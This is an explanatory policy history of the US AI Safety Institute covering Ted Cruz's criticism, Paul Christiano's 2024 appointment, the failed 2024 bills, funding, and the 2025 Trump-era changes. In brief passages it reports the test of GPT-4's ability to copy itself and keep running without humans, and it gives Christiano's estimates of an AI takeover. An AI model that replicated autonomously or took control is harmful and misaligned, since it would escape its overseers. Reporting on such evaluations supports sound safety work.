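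Cruz's letter, on the Senate Commerce Committee website, listed GovAI's contacts with American officials. GovAI's staff had commented on federal policy, lobbied in Washington and spoken at a Senate forum. The group belonged to the American AI institute's research consortium and was about to hold a conference in San Francisco with Britain's AI Safety Institute. The American institute's draft guidance on misuse cited GovAI's work several times. Cruz said GovAI "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy" because it counted unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI.

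Most of this is ordinary behaviour for a research group. Membership of an open consortium proves little, and technical guidance is supposed to cite relevant research. Cruz's legal argument also had a gap. The duty to register falls on the agent, but he described GovAI as the foreign principal, so he needed to show that someone was acting in America on its behalf. His best candidate was GovAI's American branch, which he called a shell with a "virtual office". Whether that branch should have registered was a reasonable question for the Justice Department.

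GovAI told FedScoop that it was "strictly independent" and would cooperate with the authorities if required (*Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*). It was still running a fellowship in Washington in the summer of 2026 (GovAI, *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up*, 2026).

The Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, looked for the movement's influence elsewhere. Its November 2025 investigation of Horizon found fellows who had worked on export controls, a cause many effective altruists support, and then received offers to continue working in government. A person close to Horizon told the Examiner that the fellows' opinions varied widely. Some had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI or against heavy regulation. Horizon replied that its fellows and donors "span the ideological spectrum" and that host offices decide what fellows do. Horizon was still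 recruiting for federal agencies in the summer of 2026, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

A week later, another Washington Examiner article, *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, examined the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays the salaries of reporters at outlets such as Bloomberg, the Guardian and NBC News. Open Philanthropy is its largest donor. The fellows often wrote about AI's dangers, but their subjects included self-harm, deepfakes and energy use, which many journalists cover without a grant. Tarbell said neither it nor its donors control what fellows write.

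The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (May 2026) traced Humans First, a pro-Trump campaign for AI regulation, to a project at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had funded. The Bull Moose Project accused the wider movement of planning to "hire enough Republicans to claim bipartisanship". Amy Kremer, the Trump ally who leads Humans First, said the campaign had taken no money from Moskovitz and had separated from the nonprofit before she arrived.

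The Bull Moose accusation is hard to disprove. If Open Philanthropy had funded fellows only for Democrats, critics would have called it partisan, and when fellows also work for Republicans, critics can call those placements a disguise. A Republican office that changed its position after a fellow arrived would be more useful evidence, but the Examiner did not show that this had happened.

The claim that the movement's members lean left is accurate. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which about 70% of them did. It also reports that the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" in September 2026. The slogan reflects a real disagreement about ethics, which Pirate Wires, a technology publication critical of the movement, described in July 2026. Effective altruists tend to believe that people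 everywhere, and in every generation, have an equal moral claim on us. Someone who thinks a government owes more to its own citizens has a principled reason to distrust the movement.

That disagreement could affect some decisions, such as whether America should slow its AI development for the world's sake. But testing whether models can help someone make chemical weapons protects Americans on either view. Critics who wanted to connect the ideology to the institute itself had to look at its staff, and in 2024 they found Paul Christiano, a researcher with ties to the movement.

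## The appointment of Paul Christiano in 2024

In April 2024 Paul Christiano became the institute's head of AI safety. He was a leading researcher in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, and had close ties to effective altruism. A month earlier, VentureBeat had reported that NIST employees were threatening to resign over his expected appointment. By July that report was being used to argue against establishing the institute in law.

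### Christiano's record

Christiano has a doctorate in computer science from Berkeley. At OpenAI he ran the language model alignment team, and he pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one. The developer uses their choices to train a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer, then adjusts the first model until its answers score well. Developers have used RLHF to make chatbots helpful and to stop them from giving dangerous instructions. It could also make a chatbot dodge political questions if the people comparing answers favor the ones that do.

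Christiano said in *AMA*, an online question session, that he left OpenAI largely to do more theoretical work. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and started a project there to test companies' most advanced models. That project is now part of a separate organisation, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR).

In 2023 Christiano's centre helped test whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could replicate autonomously, meaning copy itself and keep itself running without human help. The testers found the model "ineffective" at this, according to NewsBlur's copy of an Ars Technica article. Christiano feared an AI takeover, yet his centre helped test for one of its warning signs and reported a reassuring result. One test doesn't prove that he is impartial, but it is better evidence about his methods than his opinions are.

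Christiano did have ties to effective altruism. When Filan (2021) interviewed him for a podcast on AI risk, he was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre where much of the early work on longtermism took place.

Journalists paid most attention to Christiano's estimates of the chance of catastrophe. On the Bankless podcast in 2023, he said there was "something like a 10–20 percent chance" of an AI takeover in which people die. He put the overall chance of "doom" soon after AI reaches human level at perhaps 50 percent. He later gave a more careful breakdown in a blog post.

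| Outcome | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI systems take over at some point | 22% |
| AI systems that humans built take over (part of the 22%) | 15% |
| Most people die within ten years of AI that makes human labour obsolete | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within the same ten years | 46% |

The outcomes overlap, so the figures cannot be added together. The last figure is closest to the "50% chance of doom" in news reports, but it includes futures in which people survive and lose control of their destiny, and disasters from other technologies that AI helps speed up. Christiano called the numbers guesses that often changed. He said only the 15% was really related to his job, and he did not recommend that readers defer even to that.

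When NIST scientists measure a length, they state the uncertainty and explain how another laboratory can repeat the work. Christiano's estimates about the end of civilisation were guesses that nobody could repeat in this way, so it was fair to ask how he would work at a measurement agency.

### What VentureBeat reported

VentureBeat reported in early March 2024 that NIST faced "an internal crisis" because staff members and scientists had threatened to resign over Christiano's expected appointment. It cited at least two anonymous sources who it said had "direct knowledge of the situation". According to the story, employees feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism could compromise the institute's "objectivity and integrity". The appointment reportedly came directly from Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. One source alleged that Christiano had been rushed through the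 hiring process without anyone knowing until that day.

VentureBeat attributed the employees' anger only to Christiano's ties to effective altruism and longtermism. A hurried appointment from above might also have annoyed staff, regardless of his views, but VentureBeat didn't report whether it did.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, was the only named expert quoted on the appointment, and his comments supported both sides. He said he understood the scientists' apprehension, because NIST was known for "methodical measurement research" and was now entering "uncharted territory" by testing for hypothetical risks. He hoped Raimondo would reconsider the appointment if it drove out the agency's best scientists. But he called Christiano "extremely qualified" for work that Biden's AI order had given NIST, including tests for chemical, biological,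 radiological and nuclear risks.

A repost of the early version of VentureBeat's story, *NIST staffers revolt against expected appointment of ‘effective altruist’ AI researcher*, includes Kaushik's worries but not his praise, and it does not describe the job as "non-political". Kaushik complained on X that the story lacked this context. He added that the order's tight deadlines required fast hiring, which he said people should celebrate. VentureBeat's later version includes his praise, the "non-political" description and his point about fast hiring.

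### How good the evidence was

The headline on the early version used the words "NIST staffers revolt". The news aggregator Techmeme's entry, *Sources* (Goldman, 2024), more carefully attributed the threats to "some NIST staff". The evidence supports little more than that. VentureBeat did not say how many people had threatened to leave, name any of them, cite a letter or an email, or say whether its sources worked at NIST. If the sources were right that nobody had known about the hiring until that day, any revolt was less than a day old.

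In *AI #55*, an edition of his weekly newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that there was a crisis and called the story part of a "smear campaign". He quoted a commenter who thought it amounted to two activists complaining in an agency of 3,500 people. Neither had evidence about who the sources were. Mowshowitz was also not neutral, since he shared Christiano's concern about human extinction.

Reporting on federal agencies often relies on anonymous sources, because employees can damage their careers by criticising a cabinet secretary's choice. Two people with direct knowledge could well have heard real threats. The story is reasonable evidence that somebody at NIST was unhappy, but weak evidence that the agency's scientists as a group opposed Christiano.

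Eli Dourado, an economist who writes on technology policy, made the objection under his own name. He said that NIST had a reputation as a non-ideological agency and that the appointment undermined that reputation "for better or for worse". Mowshowitz replied that such claims themselves damage NIST's reputation. He saw nothing ideological in caring about extinction at an office set up partly to deal with extreme risks.

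Dourado's point is hard to dismiss, because companies can ignore NIST if they think it has taken a side. An appointment can hurt the agency's reputation even if the appointee does the job fairly. But few people had experience testing frontier models for dangerous abilities, and many of them had worked with money or colleagues from the effective altruism movement. Excluding everyone with such ties would have left NIST with even fewer candidates. Christiano was already on the advisory board of Britain's AI safety institute.

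### The appointment

Raimondo confirmed Christiano's appointment and four others in mid-April. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* describes his job as designing and running tests of frontier models, with a focus on "capabilities of national security concern". He would also contribute to guidance on such tests and on measures to reduce risk. NIST created his staff page, *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), on 17 April, and it lists the same duties.

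Elizabeth Kelly remained the institute's director, and Christiano was one of seven people on its leadership team. The others included Adam Russell, a social anthropologist, and Rob Reich, a political philosopher. Some readers thought Christiano ran the institute, and Slashdot made that mistake in its headline, *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*. He was in a strong position to influence the tests, but his private forecasts were not the institute's policy.

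Ars Technica looked for signs that NIST employees were leaving over the appointment and found no public announcement from anyone considering it. The Commerce Department, which does not comment on staffing, neither confirmed nor denied any departures. No confirmed resignation over Christiano is known, though someone could have left quietly, or threatened to leave and then stayed.

The critics who spoke under their own names in April were researchers, not Republicans defending free speech. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, blamed Biden's order for directing NIST to worry about "fantasy scenarios". She thought the agency should study what people do with technology, "not what technology autonomously does". Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had led research on AI ethics at Google, mocked Christiano's forecasts as random numbers on a "cult forum".

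Gebru was right that Christiano's forecasts were not science, though he had presented them as guesses. Bender's objection applied to tests like the one Christiano's centre ran on GPT-4, but less to his new duties, because an office that examines whether a chatbot can help someone make a nerve agent is studying what people might do with technology.

### The Senate Commerce document

In July 2024 the right-wing news site Breitbart published a Senate Commerce Committee document criticising the institute and a bill to establish it in law. The bill's main sponsor was Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the committee, so the document evidently came from the Republican side, led by Ted Cruz. It combined the reported staff objections with Christiano's own writing and a new claim about censorship. The argument had four main steps:

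1. NIST's own staff had objected to Christiano because of his ties to effective altruism.
2. Christiano wanted policies that would cause "temporary pauses or slowdowns" in AI development.
3. The bill would entrench the institute, and AI systems would have to pass its assessments.
4. Judging whether AI is aligned requires sweeping powers, and such powers enable "censorship collusion" of the kind that critics alleged over the 2020 election and the pandemic.

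The first step, the staff objections, rested on VentureBeat's anonymous sources. Four months later, nobody had confirmed their account, and Ars Technica had looked for departures and found none. Even if every detail was correct, the employees had complained about scientific objectivity, and VentureBeat did not report that any of them expected Christiano to censor anyone.

The quotation about pauses is genuine and comes from *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, which Christiano posted on an effective altruism forum in October 2023, six months before he joined the government. The post mainly defended responsible scaling policies, in which a company states in advance which dangerous abilities would make it add protections or stop development.

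Christiano wrote that governments that "shared my perspective on risk" should already be adopting policies that would often lead to such pauses. For example, a government might require better security before a company trained a larger model, and the company might need time to comply. He also warned that a pause in the West alone could push development into countries with weaker rules. He thought it was defensible for companies to continue for now if they had a good plan for detecting and responding to rising risk.

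Leaving out those conditions made him look more eager to halt AI than he was, but the critics had understood his general position. He wrote that voluntary commitments were no substitute for regulation, and that a "sufficiently competent state" would regulate immediately. A senator who opposed such rules had good reason to ask whether Christiano would use the institute's tests to build a case for them. In the same post, he called Anthropic's safety policy a significant step but described its tests as "extremely rough and preliminary". The senator could also have asked about those views, because Anthropic was one of the companies whose models the institute would soon test.

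The claim that the bill would make assessments compulsory is wrong. The Senate Commerce Committee's section-by-section summary, *The Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), describes the institute's mission as helping companies and agencies develop "voluntary standards and best practices". A test programme would offer developers "the opportunity" to have their models evaluated. The bill would give NIST's director no new enforcement authority, so a company could still sell a model that had failed the tests or that it had refused to have tested. The section on testing would not require anyone to disclose information.

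Voluntary standards can become hard to avoid once customers and courts rely on them, and critics of NIST's guidance on generative AI had reason to fear this. That argument concerns what might happen after the bill passed, and the staff needed to make it separately. Critics of outside influence could have put more emphasis on another provision, which allowed the institute's director to accept gifts from public and private sources within ethics rules.

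Christiano's career shows that judging AI does not require sweeping powers. His nonprofit helped test GPT-4 without any legal authority over OpenAI. The testers needed access to the model, which the company could grant or refuse. A government would need a law to test the models of unwilling companies, and Christiano's support for regulation suggests he might have welcomed one. The institute had no power to compel testing, and the bill did not provide one.

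The word "alignment" also caused confusion. Judging whether an AI system is aligned with human values requires deciding which values count, and conservatives had good reason not to want a federal office to decide that for political questions. But Christiano's main duty was to test AI systems' capabilities, which Democrats and Republicans can check in the same way. His advice on reducing risk was closer to the critics' concern, because developers can use RLHF to suppress opinions as well as dangerous instructions.

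The final step of the censorship collusion argument would have been stronger without the claim about powers. Critics of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, had complained that its officials influenced platforms through private requests, without formal authority to give orders. If that can happen, a voluntary testing office could also be used to pressure AI companies.

A channel only makes abuse possible, however, and in July 2024 the institute had not yet signed its first testing agreements, so there was very little cooperation to examine. The staff were predicting abuse based on the history of other agencies. Christiano's published worries were about AI takeover and weak security at AI companies, not about what people say online.

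### From a scientific complaint to a partisan charge

The complaint in March was that one man's beliefs might distort NIST's measurements. Raimondo could have answered it by choosing someone else or by having outside scientists review his tests. Neither step would have answered the July document, which opposed the office itself and called on Congress to reject its statute. The document's argument about powers and censorship would have been the same if a career NIST scientist had been running the tests.

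The Senate staff were also using a complaint often made by people who wanted more of the work Cruz opposed. Like Deborah Raji, the critics VentureBeat described thought effective altruism drew attention away from algorithmic bias and misinformation. Nothing in the reporting suggests that the anonymous NIST employees shared Cruz's view, though they may not have shared these critics' view either.

Cruz kept making the charge without reference to Christiano. In his 2025 inquiry into the Future of Privacy Forum, the Senate Commerce Committee said the first draft of a Texas AI bill adopted "so-called 'safety' standards" that matched "Biden-era censorship around race and gender". Neither phrase relates to extinction, longtermism or the tests that Christiano joined the government to run.

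In 2024, however, his party had not settled on that view. The bill that the July document opposed, the US Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), eventually had four Republicans among its sponsors: Todd Young, Marsha Blackburn, Roger Wicker and Mike Rounds.

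## Biden's executive order and the fight in Congress over a statute

The sponsors of the Senate bill wanted to establish the institute by statute. The commerce secretary had created it, and most of its assignments came from Biden's AI order. A new president could revoke the order, and a new secretary could rename, shrink or close the institute, without approval from Congress.

### Why the institute looked like Democratic property

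No Republican had voted for the institute, so none had to defend it as their own work. Biden's order also combined the institute's assignments with instructions on equity in hiring and policing. Congress had voted on neither, so a Republican who liked testing AI models for chemical weapons knowledge but disliked the equity section could not vote to keep one and drop the other. It was easiest for a candidate running against Biden to condemn the whole order.

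Soon after Biden signed the executive order, Trump began signalling that he would scrap it, Fortune (2024) reported. At a rally in Iowa that December, he promised to cancel it on his first day and to "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens", according to The Washington Times (2024). He was already presenting Biden's AI policy and censorship as one problem.

The Republican Party (2024) adopted the pledge in its platform in July. It promised to "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation", and said the order "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". In its place, the party would support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". This passage, placed between promises about cryptocurrency and space, is the platform's whole policy on AI. It does not mention the institute, testing or safety. A Republican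 could therefore support both the platform and the institute, but only if someone separated the institute from the order.

Some opponents of the order objected mainly to how Biden had made the policy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the Republican platform an "unsurprising backlash" to a president acting alone. He said the White House should not have tried to make AI laws "by executive decree" (R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*). A statute would address that objection because Congress would make the decision.

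A statute would also have made the institute harder to change. Only Congress could have repealed it, and a commerce secretary could not have dropped a name or mission written into law. Republicans who voted for the statute would have had a reason to protect it later.

A statute does not guarantee funding, because Congress usually funds an agency in two steps. An authorisation sets up a programme and often names a sum, and an appropriation then provides the money, which may be less. CISA, the cybersecurity agency, lost more than a quarter of its staff in 2025 even though it had a statute that Trump had signed.

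MeriTalk reported in the summer of 2024 that the institute might not last beyond that year unless Congress acted. The institute did survive, even after Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but on terms the new administration could set by itself.

### The Senate bill and its Republican sponsors

On 31 July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee held a markup, a session in which members amend bills and vote on whether to send them to the full Senate. The agenda included the Future of AI Innovation Act, which Maria Cantwell, the committee's Democratic chair, had introduced in April with Todd Young of Indiana as her main Republican partner.

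The Republican sponsors gave their own reasons for supporting the bill. In *Commerce Committee Passes Blackburn, Cantwell, Young Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads* (2024), published by her office, Senator Marsha Blackburn pointed to new testing facilities at national laboratories such as Oak Ridge, in her state of Tennessee. She also mentioned detecting fentanyl, improving border security and identifying regulations that hold back AI. Young spoke of a "global race to advance AI" and of voluntary standards that would help innovation "while accounting for potential risks". Neither mentioned human extinction, and their arguments did not depend on that risk.

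This was close to a test of how partisan labels affect support, because the office stayed the same while its sponsors and the reasons given for it changed. At least some Republicans were willing to support it on those terms. Mike Rounds was not among the cosponsors that Blackburn's office listed in August, but he had joined by December.

The committee's version kept the name "Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute" but used less safety language. The sponsors' April version called for the institute to write guidelines for "safe development, deployment, and use" of AI, which the committee changed to "reliable and secure development, deployment, and use". The April definition of red-teaming had included a search for "harmful outputs", but the new one mentioned only structured adversarial testing. The committee also dropped the institute's task of writing voluntary guidelines on keeping AI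 systems from violating "privacy rights or other rights".

These edits partly answered the critics' argument about speech, because an official can stretch "harmful outputs" to cover an unpopular opinion much more easily than "reliable and secure". But the edits did not win over Cruz, the committee's senior Republican.

### Cruz's amendments

Before the markup, Cruz filed dozens of amendments, enough to take up hours of the session, according to Axios. One, which had no cosponsors, would have replaced the entire bill. It would have imposed a ten-year moratorium on any AI regulations in Biden's order, the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* or similar documents, and required congressional approval for every major AI rule from the Commerce Department.

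At the session he tried to remove the section that established the institute, stop the president from regulating or overseeing AI "unless explicitly authorized by an Act of Congress", and get rid of Biden's order altogether. All three attempts failed. Democrats defeated the Republican amendments mostly along party lines, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024). The official results from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) don't include counts for these votes, though they do include one 14–12 vote that day on a broadband amendment.

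Two of Cruz's demands seem to conflict, since he wanted Congress to authorise any federal oversight of AI but objected to a bill that authorised the institute. Cruz answered that the bill approved what Biden had already done. He said it would put into law a "radical AI Safety Institute" run by political staff from the White House and people from large technology companies. The claim about White House staff had some basis, since Elizabeth Kelly had come from there. The claim about technology companies had much less basis, though Paul Christiano had once worked at OpenAI.

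In his opening statement, Cruz argued that the bill came about because AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their products and then place former employees in government to write the rules. He said the companies then "dutifully applaud" the new bureaucracy, which protects them from competitors. He called this "regulatory capture", which means that an agency ends up serving the industry it oversees.

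Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, reported that week that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had all endorsed the bill. But the bill had no compulsory rules to burden their smaller rivals. The more plausible risk to them was that customers would come to expect a federal evaluation, which a small company would struggle to get as quickly as OpenAI could.

Cruz also dismissed existential dangers as "all theoretical", because nobody had yet seen AI do such damage. That was true, but tests for catastrophic misuse are useful only if they come before it. In the same speech he named "cybersecurity vulnerabilities" as a risk that Congress could guard against now (Senate Commerce Committee). Cyberattacks were a main subject of the draft guidance the institute had published that week, so his stated priorities on cybersecurity were closer to the institute's work than his speech suggested.

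The committee then approved the bill by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each member voted. It approved a related bill, the CREATE AI Act, in a 19–7 roll call vote. That bill would give researchers access to computing power.

### The ban on equity guidance

The most important Cruz amendment that the committee accepted became section 304 of the bill. It would have required the president to issue a directive to every federal agency within seven days of the bill becoming law. The directive would have forbidden any rule, policy or guidance that required, recommended, promoted or encouraged any of 13 ideas.

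Nine of the 13 were about race and sex in general, for example that one race is inherently superior or that the United States is "fundamentally racist or sexist". The last four were about AI:

- Designers should build AI systems "in an equitable way that prevents disparate impacts" on protected groups.
- Developers should modify their input data to prevent such impacts.
- Developers should assess a system's unequal effects, or its effects on equity, before they put it to use.
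- Agencies should review developers' input data to make sure that a system fits the agency's view of "bias or misinformation" and contains nothing contrary to the government's position.

The first nine would probably have changed little, because federal agencies do not claim in their AI advice that one race is superior. The next three would have changed a good deal. For example, Obermeyer and colleagues studied a hospital program that rated Black patients as healthier than they were. An agency could still have advised hospitals to check that medical costs are a good measure of illness, since that is a question of accuracy. But it could not have advised them to expose the fault by testing, before using such a program, whether it gave Black patients less care than equally sick white patients.

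The ban covered recommendations as well as requirements, so it would have applied to NIST's voluntary advice. It also conflicted with the White House budget office's March 2024 memo, which required agencies to check some of their own AI systems for discrimination. NIST still had a duty under the 2020 act to support standards for finding bias, so it would have had to publish methods for measuring bias without encouraging anyone to act on the results.

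The fourth idea on the list came from the argument about censorship. If Congress had banned it, critics would have had a legal safeguard against officials who wanted to vet training data for misinformation. The same clause would have bound Republican administrations, because officials who reviewed a supplier's training data for "woke" bias would also have been applying their own view of bias.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped write the Blueprint, said the amendment would destroy Cantwell's bill and that it "guts" Biden's order and any future federal action on AI. He was right about federal work on discrimination but overstated the rest. Section 304 would not have stopped the institute from testing whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a nerve agent.

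Democrats accepted the amendment for tactical reasons. In a statement that IT Brew reproduced, a committee spokesperson said Cantwell had not wanted to give Cruz "a platform to amplify divisive rhetoric and delay committee progress" and had accepted the amendment "knowing there will be many opportunities to fix the legislation". The other Republican senators supported the amendment. The committee had already postponed the markup several times, and a debate on race could have taken up the day.

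The decision kept the bill moving, but section 304 was not fixed at the later opportunities and was still in the bill when Cantwell formally reported it to the Senate in December. The section would have banned much of the government's work on algorithmic discrimination, so Democrats who wanted a statute for the institute would have had to remove the section or vote for the ban.

The next section of the bill dealt with a complaint that had more support outside the Republican Party, about agency fellows paid by private donors. Before a fellow could work on AI under the act, the fellow and the head of the agency would both have had to certify that the fellow would not perform "inherently governmental functions", which only federal employees may do. Each agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, would have reported every year how many fellows the agency used, what they did and who paid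 them. These reports would have given Congress much of the information that Cruz had found missing in his inquiry into borrowed staff.

### The House bill

In the House, Jay Obernolte introduced a simpler bill, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, on 9 September 2024. It would have done little beyond authorising the institute and its research consortium. Republican staff said they had left out the Senate's prize competitions and testing facilities because NIST could already do such work. The co-sponsors included Ted Lieu, who led the House AI task force with Obernolte, and the two senior members of the Science Committee, Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren. The committee approved the bill by voice vote on 11 September.

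Obernolte's bill would have renamed the institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. Lofgren said she was "disappointed". She accepted that the mission would stay the same but worried that a new name would cause confusion at home and abroad. The summary in the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) still listed "safety", robustness and resilience among the qualities of AI systems that the centre would evaluate.

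Republicans who wanted to keep the office were the first to try to take "safety" out of its name, nine months before Trump's commerce secretary did it. They may have thought a less political name would help the bill pass, or that "reliability" better described what NIST measures. Lofgren, a Democrat, disliked the change but still thought the bill was worth supporting.

Members argued more about money. The bill authorised $10 million, and Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, proposed removing that limit. She pointed out that Britain and Canada were spending far more on their own institutes. Lucas replied that $10 million was "more than enough" and that he would not hand over "a blank check". According to FedScoop's *Legislation to codify NAIRR, authorize safety body among nine AI bills passed*, he said NIST had spent $5 million on all of its AI work in fiscal year 2024. That figure is hard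 to reconcile with the $10 million the institute alone received that year. Stevens withdrew her amendment.

### Why Congress passed nothing in 2024

Both bills had broad support outside Congress. Two days before the Senate markup, a coalition of companies, universities and advocacy groups wrote to the Commerce Committee. They argued that a "statutory basis" would ensure that companies of all sizes kept a voice in the standards the institute developed, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2024), one of the organisers. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Scale AI endorsed the House bill.

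In October more than 60 companies and groups asked the leaders of both parties in both chambers to make the institute's authorisation a priority that year, in a letter organised by the trade association ITI and the advocacy group ARI (ITI and ARI, 2024). They described the goal as American competitiveness and national security. The supporters included AI developers and people who worry about what those developers are building. Their alliance shows that many of the companies whose models the institute would test did not regard it as a threat, though Cruz could see it as further evidence of capture.

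The most obvious obstacle was time, as Congress was about to leave for the election campaign. DLA Piper warned in *AI legislation advances in US House of Representatives* (2024) that the House bills faced an uncertain future because of the calendar, "not because they are controversial". Supporters hoped to attach them to the annual defence bill or a spending package in the weeks after the election. Tony Samp, the firm's head of AI policy, told Axios that November and December had "always been the window for eventual compromise on AI legislation".

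The two chambers also had to agree on a single text, and their bills gave the institute different names and duties. House Democratic staff said the biggest differences were over how much the mission should focus on safety and misuse, though they thought negotiators could settle them. Section 304 would have been harder to settle because the pared-down House bill had no equivalent.

Trump's victory in November gave the bills' opponents less reason to compromise. Republicans were about to control the White House and both chambers, and Cruz was in line to chair the Commerce Committee, so anyone who disliked the institute could simply wait. Cantwell reported her bill on 18 December, days before Congress finished its work. The Senate never voted on it, although Chuck Schumer, who as majority leader decided which bills came to the floor, was a cosponsor. The Lobby's *AI Advancement and Reliability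 Act of 2024* (2024), a bill-tracking page, lists no action on the House bill after the committee vote in September. Both bills expired when the new Congress met in January 2025.

The partisan label may not explain why the Senate bill failed. The CREATE AI Act, which was about computing power for researchers and did not involve the institute, had sponsors from both parties and passed committees in both chambers in 2024, but it also failed to become law, as most bills do. The label probably did more damage by slowing the Senate bill in July and getting section 304 added to it than by defeating it in December, when there was little time left to pass anything.

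### The institute's money

No statute established the institute, so it relied on the money Congress gave it each year through NIST's budget. A federal fiscal year begins on 1 October of the calendar year before the one it is named for.

| Fiscal year | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million | Initial funding from Congress |
| 2024 | $10 million | One-time award in July from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving agencies' technology |
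| 2025 | No separate new figure | Congress largely extended the previous year's funding |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million | Appropriation |

Congress cut NIST's overall budget by nearly 12% in the year the new office received its initial funding, so the office was competing with older laboratories for money. Stevens welcomed the award from the modernisation fund but told FedScoop that AI safety needed "consistent and sufficient appropriations".

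The institute's funding stayed about the same after Republicans won full control of Congress. A Congress with a Democratic Senate provided $10 million in the institute's first year, and a Republican Congress provided up to $10 million for 2026. Republicans kept this small budget line without increasing it, though they could easily have removed it if they had come to see the office as a censorship agency.

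### Obernolte's bill of 2026

Obernolte tried again in the next Congress. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for his new bill, which would have put the institute into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The institute was then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), so the bill would have replaced "Standards" with "Security" and kept the initials. The new name describes the office's mission as security and help for the industry. Security was the part of its work that Cruz had found easiest to accept in 2024.

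The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal year 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in all. Obernolte himself called that "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, ten times the current appropriation, because he thought the centre would have too many responsibilities for the smaller sum. He also proposed lifting a cap on how many "critical technical experts" it could hire. He withdrew both amendments, saying nobody could yet know the right numbers.

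Brian Babin of Texas, the committee's Republican chairman, also supported a higher figure, but he wanted to authorise the centre "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill", according to Roll Call. In 2024 Democrats had asked for more money, and the Republican chairman at the time had warned of a blank cheque. Now two leading Republicans agreed that $20 million was too little, and they worried mainly about how to get more without losing votes.

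The same day, the committee advanced separate bills that would direct NIST to set up a voluntary programme for tracking flaws in AI systems and to support research on where digital content comes from. The 2024 Senate bill had given the institute similar work on digital content. Members also voted 29–0 for another attempt to create the research computing programme that the CREATE AI Act had failed to establish.

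Obernolte was also drafting a larger package with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would combine a statute for the institute with safety provisions for frontier models and would override many state AI laws. The package gives the statute a second route to passage but ties it to one of the most disputed questions in AI policy, whether federal law should override state law. Some supporters of the statute may oppose the package to keep their own states' protections.

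No floor vote on the bill had been reported by early December 2026, and the institute was using a third name, CAISSI, not the one the committee had approved. If neither the bill nor the larger package passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the institute's supporters will have to start again, and the administration will remain free to decide the office's name and duties.

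## What the Trump administration changed at the institute in 2025

The bills to establish the institute expired in January 2025, so the new administration could reshape or close it without asking Congress. Over the following year, officials' public statements about AI safety were much harsher than their treatment of the institute. They took "safety" out of its name, rewrote its agreement with research partners and gave it new work on Chinese AI. But they kept its main job, testing advanced models for dangerous abilities, and spared technical staff during dismissals at NIST.

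### The January orders

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) cancelled it along with 77 other Biden orders and memoranda. Trump justified the whole list by attacking DEI, open borders and "climate extremism", and gave no separate reason for including AI. The revocation kept a campaign promise, but it is poor evidence of his views on testing models for chemical weapons knowledge.

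Revoking Biden's executive order on AI ended the reporting requirement for developers of the largest models, which the institute had never been responsible for enforcing. The revocation didn't close the institute, which the commerce secretary had created and Congress had funded. NIST had already published most of the documents the order called for.

Three days later Trump signed a second order, *Executive Order 14179* (White House, 2025), in which he wrote that American AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He defined "artificial intelligence" but not "ideological bias". Fortune (2025) pointed out that he also didn't name the existing policies he thought were holding AI back.

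Trump assigned three White House advisers, including David Sacks, his special adviser for AI, to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and find anything that might get in the way of "America's global AI dominance". Agencies would then suspend, revise or cancel those actions where the law allowed. The review could cover the institute's testing agreements and its draft guidance on misuse.

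The order gave the institute's defenders an argument. Trump described the purpose of AI dominance as "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security", and testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon plainly serves national security. But he gave the advisers 180 days to produce an action plan, so the institute spent its first six months under Trump without knowing what he wanted from it.

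### Kelly's departure and the Paris summit

Elizabeth Kelly left on 5 February, a year after Raimondo named her director. Dastin, reporting for Reuters, quoted her as saying that the institute's mission "remains vital to the future of AI innovation". There is no public evidence that anyone forced her out. She had helped write Biden's AI order (Whitford, 2025, *US AI Safety Institute head Kelly departs*), and officials with that kind of background often leave when the White House changes hands. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had left at the start of the year to run the private American National Standards Institute, so both the AI institute and NIST, its parent agency, lacked a permanent head.

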